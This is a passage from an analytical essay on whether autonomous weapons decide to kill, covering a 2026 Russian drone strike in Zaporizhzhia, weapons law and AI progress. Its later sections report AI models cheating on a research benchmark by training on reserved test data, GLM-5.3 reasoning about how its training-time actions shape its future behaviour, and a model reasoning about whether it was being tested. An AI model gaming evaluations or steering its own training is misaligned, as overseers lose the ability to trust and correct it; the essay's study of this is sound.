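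The petrol station was probably a deliberate target, since somebody in the Russian forces seems to have decided that petrol stations, where there are usually people, were worth attacking. DSnews, a Ukrainian news site, reported that Russian forces struck petrol stations in both the Zaporizhzhia and Kharkiv regions that same morning. Three days later a drone hit another one in Zaporizhzhia and killed one person, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

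### What investigators found in the wreckage

The first clue was that the Molniyas had video cameras but no antennas through which an operator could have controlled them, according to Meduza's (2026) summary of Kramer's report. None of the six or so drones in the group was transmitting radio signals. That alone wouldn't prove much, because both sides also fly drones that a pilot steers through a long fibre-optic cable, and those don't transmit radio signals either.

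Investigators found more telling evidence inside the drones, where a computer held pictures and code that a pilot watching through the camera would not have needed. The computer was a Jetson Orin, a small model that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars to people building robots and machine-vision systems. The Russians had not encrypted it, so Ukrainian experts could see the stored pictures of terrain, which the drone compared with its camera's view to stay on course. They could also read code listing the categories of object that the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

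Matching the ground against stored terrain pictures is not new. AIN and Molfar point out that American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already doing this with camera images in the 1980s. Only the list of target categories is relevant to whether the drone selected its own target.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, much of it comes from other Molniya drones. Ukrainian officials showed Kramer's team the remains of two that had failed to explode, each with its Nvidia module. Officials said they had also recovered an unencrypted module from the fatal drone, but, as Meduza noticed, Kramer's article shows no remains of that drone. This may be why the experts said only that it was "most likely" heading for propane tanks. Second, nearly all of the evidence reached the public through Ukraine, which is at war with the country it accuses. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson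 Orins, but that does not show what the modules did.

However, Ukrainian specialists had reported the same design before these deaths, so the reports were not an attempt to explain them. On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises the defence minister, said that a Molniya with "only a camera and a computer" had attacked a Ukrainian site. He called this a bad sign, according to InternetUA, because he had previously seen the arrangement only in the V2U. Two days later he warned that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, DSnews reported. The drones that hit the city that week therefore probably had no pilots.

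We can therefore be fairly confident that no person chose the object this drone was aiming at when it crashed. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting had killed civilians. Without the words "Russian" and "civilians", the test near Bakhmut might count as the first case instead. Nor was this the first time a weapon had killed people nobody picked, since mines had done so long before.

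### One attack in July and another in August

On the day of the attack, nobody described it as a machine's decision. The news agency RBC-Ukraine ran the headline "Russia struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, there are dead and wounded" and reported two dead and nine injured at that stage. The head of the regional administration, Ivan Fedorov, said that a Russian drone had hit the station's grounds, according to the news site Glavnoe. Even the Russian site Lenta.ru, passing on Beskrestnov's warning about the earlier Molniya, had written only that the drone attacked its target "without a pilot", and had made no claim about who decided to attack.

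After Kramer's article appeared on 24 August, other outlets described the same attack in different terms. The Ukrainian weekly Dzerkalo Tyzhnia summarised it in a line above its report. The Polish technology site Spider's Web published *Maszyna sama wybrała cel i zabiła* (2026) ("The machine itself chose the target and killed"). Katola's article for Euromaidan Press followed the next day. In September the Canadian peace campaigner Steve Staples wrote *The AI drone that killed on its own* (2026). All four also mentioned what people had done.

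| Source | Words about the machine | Words about people in the same piece |
|---|---|---|
| Dzerkalo Tyzhnia | The computer, "and not a human", decided to strike the station | People programmed the drone to fly to that station |
| Spider's Web | "The machine itself chose the target and killed" | It followed priorities that somebody had loaded beforehand |
| Katola | It "chose its own target" | Its code "told it what to look for" |
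| Staples | It "killed on its own" | Russia sent it to strike a petrol station |

The first of these is wrong by its own account. If people programmed the drone to fly to the station in order to attack it, then people decided to strike the station, and the computer at most chose which part to hit. The other three are imprecise but not exactly false. "Chose its own target" is true if "target" means the propane tank, but not if it means the petrol station.

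The Polish piece goes furthest, with a picture description that reads "AI consciously killed a human". None of the evidence concerns consciousness, and the article describes a program that looked for propane in a camera image. The word is striking because Sparrow thought we could go on treating a machine as a kind of landmine only if it lacked consciousness, though an editor may only have meant "deliberately".

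Unlike those writing in July, people who wrote about the killing in August knew that there had been no pilot. That was a good reason to change the description, though it is unclear how much of a change it justifies, and it would be unfair to call the August accounts merely sensational.

### Two readings of the same crash

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, gave Kramer the best-known description. He predicted that in a few years we would be living in a "Terminator" film, insisted that this was no joke, and then said, "Machines are making decisions to strike". Dzerkalo Tyzhnia quotes him as calling it a risk for the whole world.

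Someone who thinks that Sparrow's third scenario has arrived could cite this remark as evidence. Sparrow's threshold was that we want to say the robot itself made the decision, and this officer does want to say so. His view carries more weight than that of a distracted participant in an online survey, because his job is to understand these weapons and investigators had taken several of them apart. He could also point out that nobody in Russia was watching when the software settled on an object, and that nobody could have called the drone back. No operator could have told us what the drone was aiming at in its last seconds, or why. To explain that, we have to mention what its software recognised.

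On the other reading, Minaiev was describing a weapon that works like a landmine. A mine's designer decides what will set it off, a soldier decides where to put it, and it then explodes without further human input. In Zaporizhzhia, engineers decided that propane tanks would count as targets, and an operator decided which petrol station to attack. Sparrow's landmine model allows for sophisticated targeting computers as long as nobody seriously thinks they have minds, and Minaiev's remark doesn't suggest that he thinks they do. He was warning the world about where such weapons lead, and people naturally use strong verbs in warnings. The Ukrainian expert who called the same drone "a preprogrammed tool" was describing the same mechanism.

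The second reading fits the facts better, partly because investigators could read the code to find out what the drone was built to attack, so they did not have to guess at its motives. They may not be able to explain why its network matched one patch of an image and not another, but that is a question about image recognition, and ascribing a motive to the drone wouldn't help to answer it.

The drone also didn't select the people it killed. Even if the software literally decided something, it decided to hit a propane tank, and it then flew into a building. No report of the code mentions any category for people sheltering beside a wall, so their presence could not have affected what the drone did. A human pilot who made the same mistake would not have decided to kill those three people either, but he would have decided to attack a place where somebody was likely to die. In this case, whoever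 chose to attack a petrol station on a Monday morning made that decision about people's lives.

How much the machine contributed depends on whether the software's turn towards the tanks took the drone into the building. If it did, the software's selection of the tanks helps explain why these three died and not others. If the programmed route already led over the building, the selection hardly mattered, and an older drone flying to fixed coordinates would have crashed into the same wall.

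The Zaporizhzhia reports also lack the third scenario's discomfort about holding people responsible. Meduza and The Insider both take an interest in the drone's computer, but neither quotes anyone who thinks the Russians who launched it are less to blame because it had no pilot. This agrees with the experiments in which people blamed a general more, if anything, for sending a robot. The Patriot shootings were nearly the reverse, because nobody was held personally responsible and the inquiries did not say that the computer had decided.

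The strongest language about a machine deciding to kill concerns a drone that people had sent to blow up a petrol station, even though the machine settled more in the case of the F/A-18, where no one had ordered the launch. Four cases are too few to explain the difference, and the Patriot killed airmen on its own side, which gave officials good reason to call it an accident. But one plausible explanation is that people in 2026, unlike those in 2003, had been hearing for several years that computers think.

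An air defence commander, several editors and a peace campaigner have all attributed real deaths to a decision made by a weapon. More reports like these would not establish whether they are right. Ukraine already has more useful evidence in the modules from drones that failed to explode. Engineers could run the software on footage of a petrol station with people standing beside the tanks, then on the same footage without the people, and see whether the software responded differently.

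## How law and governments assign the decision

Lawyers can say whose attack it was without such a test, though engineers would need one to learn what the drone responds to. Treaties, military directives and diplomatic texts nearly always attribute a killing to people by rule, whatever the machine did. Some of their wording still implies that the machine decides more than the drafters may have intended.

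### Accountability that cannot move to a machine

Most diplomacy on these weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Under one of them, humans must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

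The principle that accountability "cannot" be transferred to machines is a prohibition, like "you can't park here". If the transfer were impossible, nobody would need a principle against it. States were undertaking not to accept "the machine did it" as an answer. They needed no theory of machine minds for that, just as a legislature can make owners pay for dog bites without supposing that any owner decided someone should be bitten. Another of the principles is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology.

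The formula remained in later drafts. In December 2025 the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a working draft by the convention's expert group, held states and individuals responsible "for their decisions with regard to LAWS". This covers what they decided, but it doesn't specify who is responsible for an outcome that nobody decided on.

### Who selects and who decides

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets an operator has selected, and as autonomous if it can select targets itself. American officials therefore openly accept that a machine can select a target. The 2012 version defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is "to be engaged", which is close to what most people would call deciding to attack it.

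The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", and those who authorise or operate the weapons must follow the law of war. The Congressional Research Service explains that people must be involved in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but needn't control each attack. An autonomous drone may therefore choose which lorry to attack, provided that officers have used their judgement in letting it choose among the lorries on that road.

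The ICRC goes further in its 2026 position paper. To proponents who describe autonomous weapons as making a "decision", it replies that the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack "is always made by a human". It also says that users do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike.

The two statements are compatible because the ICRC thinks an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, so every later strike belongs to an attack that a human has already started. Lawyers disagree about this, and some think the attack begins when the weapon finds a target. One of the ICRC's reasons is that humans must assess the lawfulness of each attack, and with these weapons they can do so only beforehand. It also cites the convention's rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

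This is a sensible reading of the law, since it stops an officer from claiming that the attack started after he had left. But it makes "always" true partly by definition. The ICRC infers who carried out the attack from what the law requires, and the same reasoning would apply to a robot with a mind as good as ours.

Under this reading, commanders must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. The ICRC says that if a user cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, using it is "tantamount to blind firing".

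### The expert report and the November conference

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a report containing elements of a future agreement. It describes lethal autonomous weapon systems as capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing death "without intervention by a human being operating the system", but the drafters avoided the word "deciding". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that the report also covers loose combinations of components. In a network, a sensor might find a target, software might confirm it and a separate weapon might fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next, so anyone claiming that the robot itself had decided would first have to identify which robot they meant.

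Sari also thinks the word "capable" makes the description much broader. A drone with an autonomous mode would presumably count even when its operator approved every strike, so putting a weapon in this class doesn't show who chose the target in a given attack.

In the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting the day before the experts adopted the report, Peru's delegate praised the draft for recognising that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Several other delegates regretted losing a paragraph that, as Chile's delegate described it, would have banned making weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final text did not reflect all the progress states had made but was good enough to start negotiating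 from.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Magnus Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the last night, delegates were considering a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were gone by half past three. States agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument. Løvold, who wants a treaty, thinks this gives Russia and the United States a veto over any binding rules.

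The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write the text, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference's Swiss president called the compromise a "significant step forward". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

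Russia argued that existing law governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Their opponents replied that nobody wrote the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. Neither side proposed holding machines responsible. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March describes one version of the opponents' concern, that the law places duties on states and individuals but not on machines. A rule that humans remain accountable doesn't identify which human is accountable when a machine does something that no individual had a duty to prevent.

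### A commander who did not foresee the victims

This matters most in criminal law, because a court has to convict a particular person. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must normally prove "intent and knowledge". A person intends an action if they mean to do it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 the court's appeal judges interpreted that phrase to mean virtual certainty, so knowing that a consequence might happen is not enough.

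Suppose a commander sets a drone's target category to military lorries and sends it to search ten kilometres of road for an hour. It destroys a lorry carrying fleeing villagers and kills them. The commander meant to launch the drone, but whether the commander intended to kill civilians depends on what he or she knew at launch.

| What the commander knew at launch | Intent under Article 30 | Other possible consequences |
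|---|---|---|
| The lorries on that road were full of villagers | Yes, because their deaths were practically certain | Punishment under national law |
| Some of the lorries might be carrying villagers | Probably not, because a risk is not a certainty | Conviction for recklessness in some other courts |
| Nothing, having ignored the reconnaissance reports | No, because carelessness is not intent | Discipline, and a claim against the state |
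| Nothing, after every reasonable check | No | Perhaps none |

In the second row, the outcome depends on the court. In the 2003 case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so wilfully. In the last two rows the deaths were unforeseen, so the International Criminal Court would have great difficulty convicting anyone of intentionally attacking civilians.

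The legal scholar Michael Schmitt thinks existing law can hold the responsible people to account. In a 2013 reply to critics of autonomous weapons, he argued that a human can be responsible for an engagement even when no human takes part in it. Somebody programs the weapon, and a person who programs it to do things that amount to war crimes is accountable for them. So is a superior who knew or should have known and did nothing.

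In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to face prosecution. Of the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, he writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". He adds that once jamming has cut the link, only what people entered before launch can be used as evidence against them, and investigators may be unable to establish what the drone detected. He also objects that the experts' report assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the systems.

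That contrast is weaker than it sounds. A gunner who shells a crowded market doesn't select a victim either, yet courts readily find that the gunner meant to attack civilians. If the Russians who sent the drone knew that the petrol station was an ordinary civilian one, they intended to attack a civilian object, which is itself a crime. The drone's choice among propane tanks gives them no defence. The category matters legally only if it was a lawful target, such as military lorries.

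Even when the category of target is lawful, many cases would be legally no different with a human at the controls. A pilot who honestly mistakes the villagers' lorry for a military transport also lacks the intent to kill civilians. The outcome differs when a person on the spot would have noticed a reason not to fire. If soldiers are standing beside their lorry with their hands up, a pilot who sees them and fires commits a war crime. A drone may record the same scene and strike, but the commander knew nothing of the surrender and the drone cannot stand trial. The gap Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes therefore consists largely of killings that would have been crimes if a person had been watching. Schmitt is right that a human decided to launch, but that decision may not have been criminal.

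Prosecutors might narrow the gap by treating the launch itself as the crime. The ICRC warns in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that using autonomous weapons against people could violate the ban on denying "quarter", which means fighting so as to leave no survivors. A commander who knowingly sends out a weapon that cannot spare anyone has arguably denied quarter. The defence would point out that a bomb can't accept a surrender either, and the court would have to explain why a drone that searches for people is worse.

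Another difficulty is that judging intent one attack at a time suits a person who fires one weapon better than a person who sets a policy for thousands. If an army launches a thousand drones and each has a 1% chance of killing civilians unlawfully, its commander can be almost sure that some of them will. Yet the commander can truthfully say of any one launch that such a death was very unlikely.

### Commanders and states

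Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets a lower standard for military commanders, who are responsible for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps. This standard requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and the court can try only human beings. If the drone is a tool, it has committed no crime for which its commander could answer. The doctrine would fit much better if the robot were a soldier that had made its own decision, a description that drafters of official texts carefully avoid. It still applies to a commander whose human operators misuse their drones.

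State responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty mind. A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, including launching a drone, and it owes reparation for an unlawful attack even when no individual is guilty. Unlike the strict liability that Sparrow expected for commanders, state responsibility requires a breach of the law, so the state may owe nothing for an attack that followed every rule.

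### "Machines should not decide who lives or dies"

Campaigners against these weapons, by contrast, speak of machines making the decision. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sparrow helped to found in 2009, declared that machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people. In December 2026 the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, with the summary "Machines should not decide who lives or dies".

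Taken literally, the slogan implies that machines can make this decision, since otherwise there would be no need to campaign against it. The slogan is also hard to reconcile with the ICRC's position paper. If a human always makes the decision to attack, the blog appears to demand an end to something that never happens. The slogan could also help officers avoid blame, which campaigners don't want. In a statement to the expert group in March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the wording that responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, and added that responsibility is meaningful only where people have meaningful control.

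The natural reply is that "decide" here means only "select". People who work with these systems often use the word that way. Sari writes of networks made up of "sensors, deciders and effectors", where a decider is just the part that processes the data. On this reading, the slogan is an objection to weapons that pick out people by sensor and software, which the V2U or a mine can do without a mind. The reply is fair and makes the slogan consistent with everything in the position paper, but the slogan loses some of its force, which comes from the picture of a machine weighing up a human life.

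A better version of the objection, close to Sparrow's argument from respect, doesn't depend on the machine deciding anything. Gunners who shell a trench have at least judged that the people in it are soldiers, but when a drone searches a town for anyone who matches a profile, people have judged only the profile and the area.

The ICRC does not use the verb "decide" when it drafts law. The paragraph it proposed to the expert group in August would ban LAWS designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording is almost identical to the definition of a mine in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. A government could agree to the ICRC's paragraph without taking a view on whether machines decide.

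## How far robots that decide to kill depend on progress in AI research

Governments can agree to ban weapons that fire at people without any advance in computing, but Sparrow's third scenario may require one. In 2010 Sparrow said that research into genuine artificial intelligence would determine whether military robots ever made their own decisions to kill. He might have meant that the robots would need abilities that only such research could supply, or that "the robot decided to kill" would be false of any machine without genuine AI, whatever else it could do.

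If he meant that nobody would say it until then, he was wrong. People said it about a cheap Molniya in August 2026, and in Dawtry and Callan's experiments, changing a machine's label was enough to make people see more agency in it.

The claim that a robot has a soldier's abilities and the claim that it decides to kill need separate tests. If deciding requires consciousness, a robot without it might match a soldier in every ability that bears on whether to shoot and still not decide anything.

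### What "genuine" meant in 2007

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow first described weapons that engineers were already building and then turned to a more distant prospect, weapons with genuine "artificial intelligence". He relied on popular books by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticists Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks, and the historian George Dyson. These writers predicted that machines would be conscious, intelligent and more capable than humans before the end of the century, and some expected this much sooner.

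Sparrow asked what would follow if the forecasts came true, but he didn't accept everything in them. He believed machines would never be able to suffer in the way punishment requires, so even the machines these writers predicted would probably end up in the same grey area as child soldiers.

He also mentioned, in an endnote citing the philosopher Mary Midgley, that autonomy might be a necessary condition of genuine intelligence. If so, his 2010 claim is close to trivial. Robots couldn't act autonomously before genuine AI existed, because we wouldn't call any AI genuine until it acted autonomously. The claim is more interesting if "genuine" refers to something we could recognise separately from autonomy, such as consciousness or general ability.

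The forecasters expected machines to develop ability and consciousness together, but ability has developed much faster. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that language models now operate computers, work with people and with each other, and carry out research projects. He recalls a night in 2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". On ability, Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts look a good deal more accurate than those of their critics.

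Nobody has a comparable result for consciousness, or an agreed way to get one. An AI system in 2026 can therefore meet much of the 2007 description without anyone knowing whether it meets the rest. Sparrow's contrast with the landmine, which lacks consciousness and volition, suggests that the rest was the part he cared about in 2010.

### Judgement when someone else sets the goal

Sparrow argued that to know whether an attack is right, a soldier may have to judge what the enemy intends, which takes some knowledge of history and politics. In 2010 he thought robots were nowhere near being able to recognise the relevant circumstances, and he saw no sign that this would change in the foreseeable future.

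AI researchers have since measured a kind of judgement that involves more than following a list of rules. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. They wrote eight open-ended AI research problems with no solutions online. The model under test described an experiment, and a separate AI system wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The model then interpreted the results and chose what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a problem, and the best human attempt on each problem was the standard for comparison.

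The strongest of the 20 models, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the human expert standard. If an expert needed 23 hours of computing to reach some score, the model would typically need about 10. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but all of it is above the human level. An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for the expert.

This is good evidence against the view that computers can only handle cases that a programmer foresaw. It is weaker evidence about war, because the model received a quick and reliable score after every attempt at a problem. A drone above a road gets no score, and it can't try again after hitting the wrong lorry. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the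 experts in this comparison had still seen their scores.

The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from chance variation. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much the results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. The model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A weapon with the same habit could act on a first impression that a careful observer would have checked.

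None of 540 solutions chosen by the models contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. Most of the experts' solutions combined known methods, and only 8% substantially changed one of those methods. Deciding does not require that sort of originality, since people rarely show it and still make decisions.

TasteVal's more important limit for Sparrow's question is that Jaffe and Sherburn set every goal themselves. The models showed judgement only about how to reach those goals, so TasteVal did not measure their ability to pick problems worth solving.

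### Noticing the school bus

Good judgement about experiments doesn't guarantee good judgement on a battlefield. In Sparrow's example of a tank towing a school bus, a weapon could identify both vehicles correctly and still fail to treat the bus as a reason to spare the tank.

If someone describes the tank case to a language model, it can give a sensible explanation of why firing would be wrong. In 2010 Sparrow considered machines that reason ethically to be science fiction, partly because no philosopher had found a formula for what is ethical. Engineers have since trained models on enormous quantities of human writing, and the models learned to discuss hard cases without anyone stating the rules. Sparrow's argument from the missing formula is therefore much weaker now.

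However, the chatbot has an advantage over a drone, since the person who typed the description had already noticed the bus and mentioned it because it mattered. A drone would have to pick the bus out of a shaky picture, among everything else in view, and treat it as a reason to turn away.

### Language models that command drones

Beldon (2015), a Royal Air Force officer, wrote in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that a truly autonomous weapon must interpret a commander's higher-level intent, analyse its own situation and act without further human influence. He classed guns like the Phalanx as automated because they only follow "if this, then that" instructions. The British government held at the time that fully autonomous weapons were unlikely to exist for many years, if ever. A year later, Horowitz considered machines that would plan a whole operation and direct other systems to attack.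 He knew of none, even in research and development, and found it hard to imagine armed forces trusting one.

Scout AI, a Californian company founded in 2024, has demonstrated a small version. TechSpot describes a closed military test in which someone entered an order into the company's Fury software. An AI model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) planned the mission and divided it among smaller models on a ground vehicle and several drones. Those models issued commands to the software that steered each machine. The system located its target and destroyed it with an explosive drone.

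New Atlas contrasts this with older military robots, which followed elaborate flowcharts of alternatives that engineers had written in advance. Fury uses a vision-language-action model. According to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, such a model takes in a written instruction and video of the robot's surroundings, and puts out commands for the robot. Engineers make one by further training a model that already handles pictures and text, using examples that pair instructions with video and with data from robots.

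Scout AI's work supports Sparrow's claim about abilities, at least in part. The company could build a machine that interprets orders in ordinary language because researchers with no particular interest in weapons had first worked out how to make language models. But as far as anyone knows, those researchers didn't have to make anything conscious, so the ability didn't require "genuine" AI in the 2007 sense.

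If a machine accepts instructions in words, unlike the guidance modules on Ukrainian drones, investigators could also tell it that a friendly unit has room for prisoners. They could then run Dennett's test and see whether the machine changes its plan for the right reason.

A person still set the goal in Scout AI's demonstration. According to the company's press release, the commander states the purpose of the mission, and Fury draws up a plan, submits it for approval before acting, and then adjusts it as the situation changes. A good staff officer does much the same, and we would say that the officer makes decisions, partly because we know the officer could object to the mission. Beldon's standard doesn't require the ability to object, so a perfectly obedient machine could meet it.

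There are also practical reasons for caution. Sparrow warned in 2010 that robots which work flawlessly in promotional videos often do much worse in chaotic conditions, and Scout AI has a commercial interest in promoting its technology. It has raised $100 million, and *An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots* quotes its ambition to build robots that "think, adapt, and act with human-level intelligence". OODA Loop's *Colby Adcock's Scout AI raises $100M to train its models for war*, from April 2026, describes a more modest plan that starts with logistics and moves to autonomous weapons soon afterwards.

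The computers on board are another limit. The model that planned the mission was about ten times the size of the ones on the vehicles, and a drone that lost contact with it would have only the small model to rely on. The armed drones most common in Ukraine carry far less computing power than those vehicles. Cheap weapons will therefore lag behind the most capable models that laboratories announce. Chips improve, though, so this is a reason to expect the ability to arrive later, rather than never.

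### Anthropic's refusal

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 was partly about whether the best AI models are ready for use in fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, explained why the company would not let the military use its models in such weapons. He wrote that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough", and that without proper oversight these weapons couldn't be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day.

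The Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), undersecretary Emil Michael accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military personally. Michael's complaint is about who should set the limits, and it doesn't contradict what Amodei said about reliability.

Amodei had some incentive to present his company as responsible, but he was also telling a large customer that the product wasn't good enough, which sellers seldom do without a reason. His objection was to the technology of the day. He allowed that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, and he had offered to help make them more reliable. He did not suggest in the statement that a machine can't really decide. A weapon reliable enough to satisfy him might still be a tool, as a reliable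 rifle is.

Meanwhile the armed forces were already using AI for an earlier step, finding targets. EurAsian Times reports that the United States attacked Iran two days after Amodei's statement, and that Anthropic's Claude played a central role. Citing The Washington Post, it also reports that AI helped American forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one target every minute and a half, but many people were presumably working at once, so we can't infer how long anyone spent on each.

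In 2007, Sparrow described software that would interpret a fighter pilot's radar data and show the results as moving icons, marked as friend or foe. The pilot would still press the button, but would depend on the computer's judgement of what was out there. Sparrow thought this raised a version of the same problem about responsibility, even though a human had the last word. Progress in AI can therefore reduce how much people decide without producing a robot that decides. This can happen without a breakthrough, once the software is good enough that officers stop checking it.

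### Aims that a machine might try to keep

Sparrow's 2007 account required a machine to have ends of its own, and no weapon in service seems to have any. Some language models have begun to produce reasoning that looks relevant. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reported an example in October. Højmark and Newman, who work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found it while reading transcripts from routine tests of GLM-5.3.

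Developers train such models partly by rewarding some of their actions, which makes similar actions more likely later. In some transcripts, GLM-5.3's written reasoning said that a bad action now might be reinforced and so become more common. Sometimes the model also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in later situations when choosing what to do. Højmark and Newman had not tried to produce such reasoning, and it appeared even in tests that did not mention training.

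To question its aim, a machine would first have to represent that aim as something that could be different. GLM-5.3 does something similar in its transcripts, where it treats its own future conduct as something that could vary depending on what it does now. No published account of a weapon describes one doing this much.

This still falls well short of GLM-5.3 having ends of its own, because the goals it seemed to be protecting were ones it thought its developers wanted. One could reply that a soldier's loyalty also comes from the army, and that defending a goal against change is some evidence of having it. However, Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the behaviour grew out of the model's attempts during training to work out what would earn a reward. A model that talks about its future character because such talk was once rewarded may not care about its character at all.

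OpenAI had a similar difficulty with one of its own models. By the end of one kind of training, the model reasoned so elaborately about the purpose of its tests that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training. If its developers can't tell, nobody should be confident about what such a model ultimately wants, or whether it can be said to want anything.

Researchers could narrow this down with an experiment in which they tell GLM-5.3 in some trials that its answers will train later models, and in others that they will delete the answers. If the model behaved differently, that would show that its reasoning about later models guides what it does. The experiment would not show where that reasoning came from, or whether the outcome mattered to the model.

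Disobedience is an even less certain sign of independent aims. In TasteVal, the most common kind of cheating was training on data that every task reserved for checking results. A model that did this was still pursuing its assigned goal, but by a method its instructions prohibited. Sparrow's aircraft would be doing much the same if it killed prisoners so that the air force would not have to guard them. The strongest models had no such violations in their official entries.

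Two of those models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused one of the eight tasks altogether. Jaffe and Sherburn reasonably treated the refusals as missing data, but they bear on Sparrow's question because a machine that could decide to kill ought to be able to decide against it. AI companies train their models to turn down certain requests, so a refusal may only mean that the developer's wishes outweighed the user's. But armies also train soldiers to refuse unlawful orders, and we don't deny that a soldier who refuses has made a decision. Any difference must lie in what the soldier understands or cares about, and we can't tell that from the refusal alone.

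### Whether better AI would be enough

If some years from now a drone can notice the bus, explain why it matters, reconsider its orders and turn back, people who think that deciding means responding to reasons will probably say that it decides. On their view, continued progress of the present kind would be enough for a robot to decide, and much of the progress needed has already happened.

Beldon held roughly this view. He thought critics who said that machines couldn't understand a commander's intent were describing the technology of 2015, not a permanent limit. The arrival of planners like Fury supports his view. In an introduction added in 2022, he admitted that AI had developed more slowly than he expected and assumed that general AI "tends towards real consciousness". He gave no argument for that assumption, and the AI of 2026 does little to support it. Models have become far more capable,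 but nobody has found a way to tell whether they have become more conscious.

Others think that robots lack something deciding requires, namely consciousness, or at least having something at stake. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that a machine could make extremely complex battlefield decisions in a fraction of a second, with more expertise than any human, and still not be responsible for them, because it could not suffer. His point was about blame, but it extends to deciding. Deciding that a prisoner should die means treating some purpose as more important than a life, and it is hard to see how anything could be important to a machine that nothing can benefit or harm.

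One objection is that a general who orders a distant strike certainly decides, even though the general may have almost nothing personal at stake. I expect a defender of Sparrow would answer that the general still knows from experience what it is like to lose something.

 

On this view, we learn very little from the trend Jaffe and Sherburn found. The leading models' efficiency on the researchers' tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and it could go on doubling for years without any model coming to care what happens to anyone. Models might never become conscious, or they might become conscious without our noticing, because no test would detect it.

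Some philosophers hold that no amount of research could produce a robot that decides, because a machine will always be a tool. Horowitz reports a practical version of this view, that the trouble starts when people imagine autonomous weapons as agents. If the tool view is right, Sparrow's claim is mistaken. The claim also fails if deciding takes very little. If a machine decides whenever we need the intentional stance to predict it, chess programs were already deciding in 1971 and no further progress is needed.

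Whether a robot itself decided to kill depends on progress in AI research only if deciding requires more than an old chess program had, but nothing that a machine could never have. That position is plausible, but experiments on AI models can't establish it. They can test whether a machine responds to reasons, but not whether responding to reasons is enough to count as deciding.

### Forecasts of superintelligence

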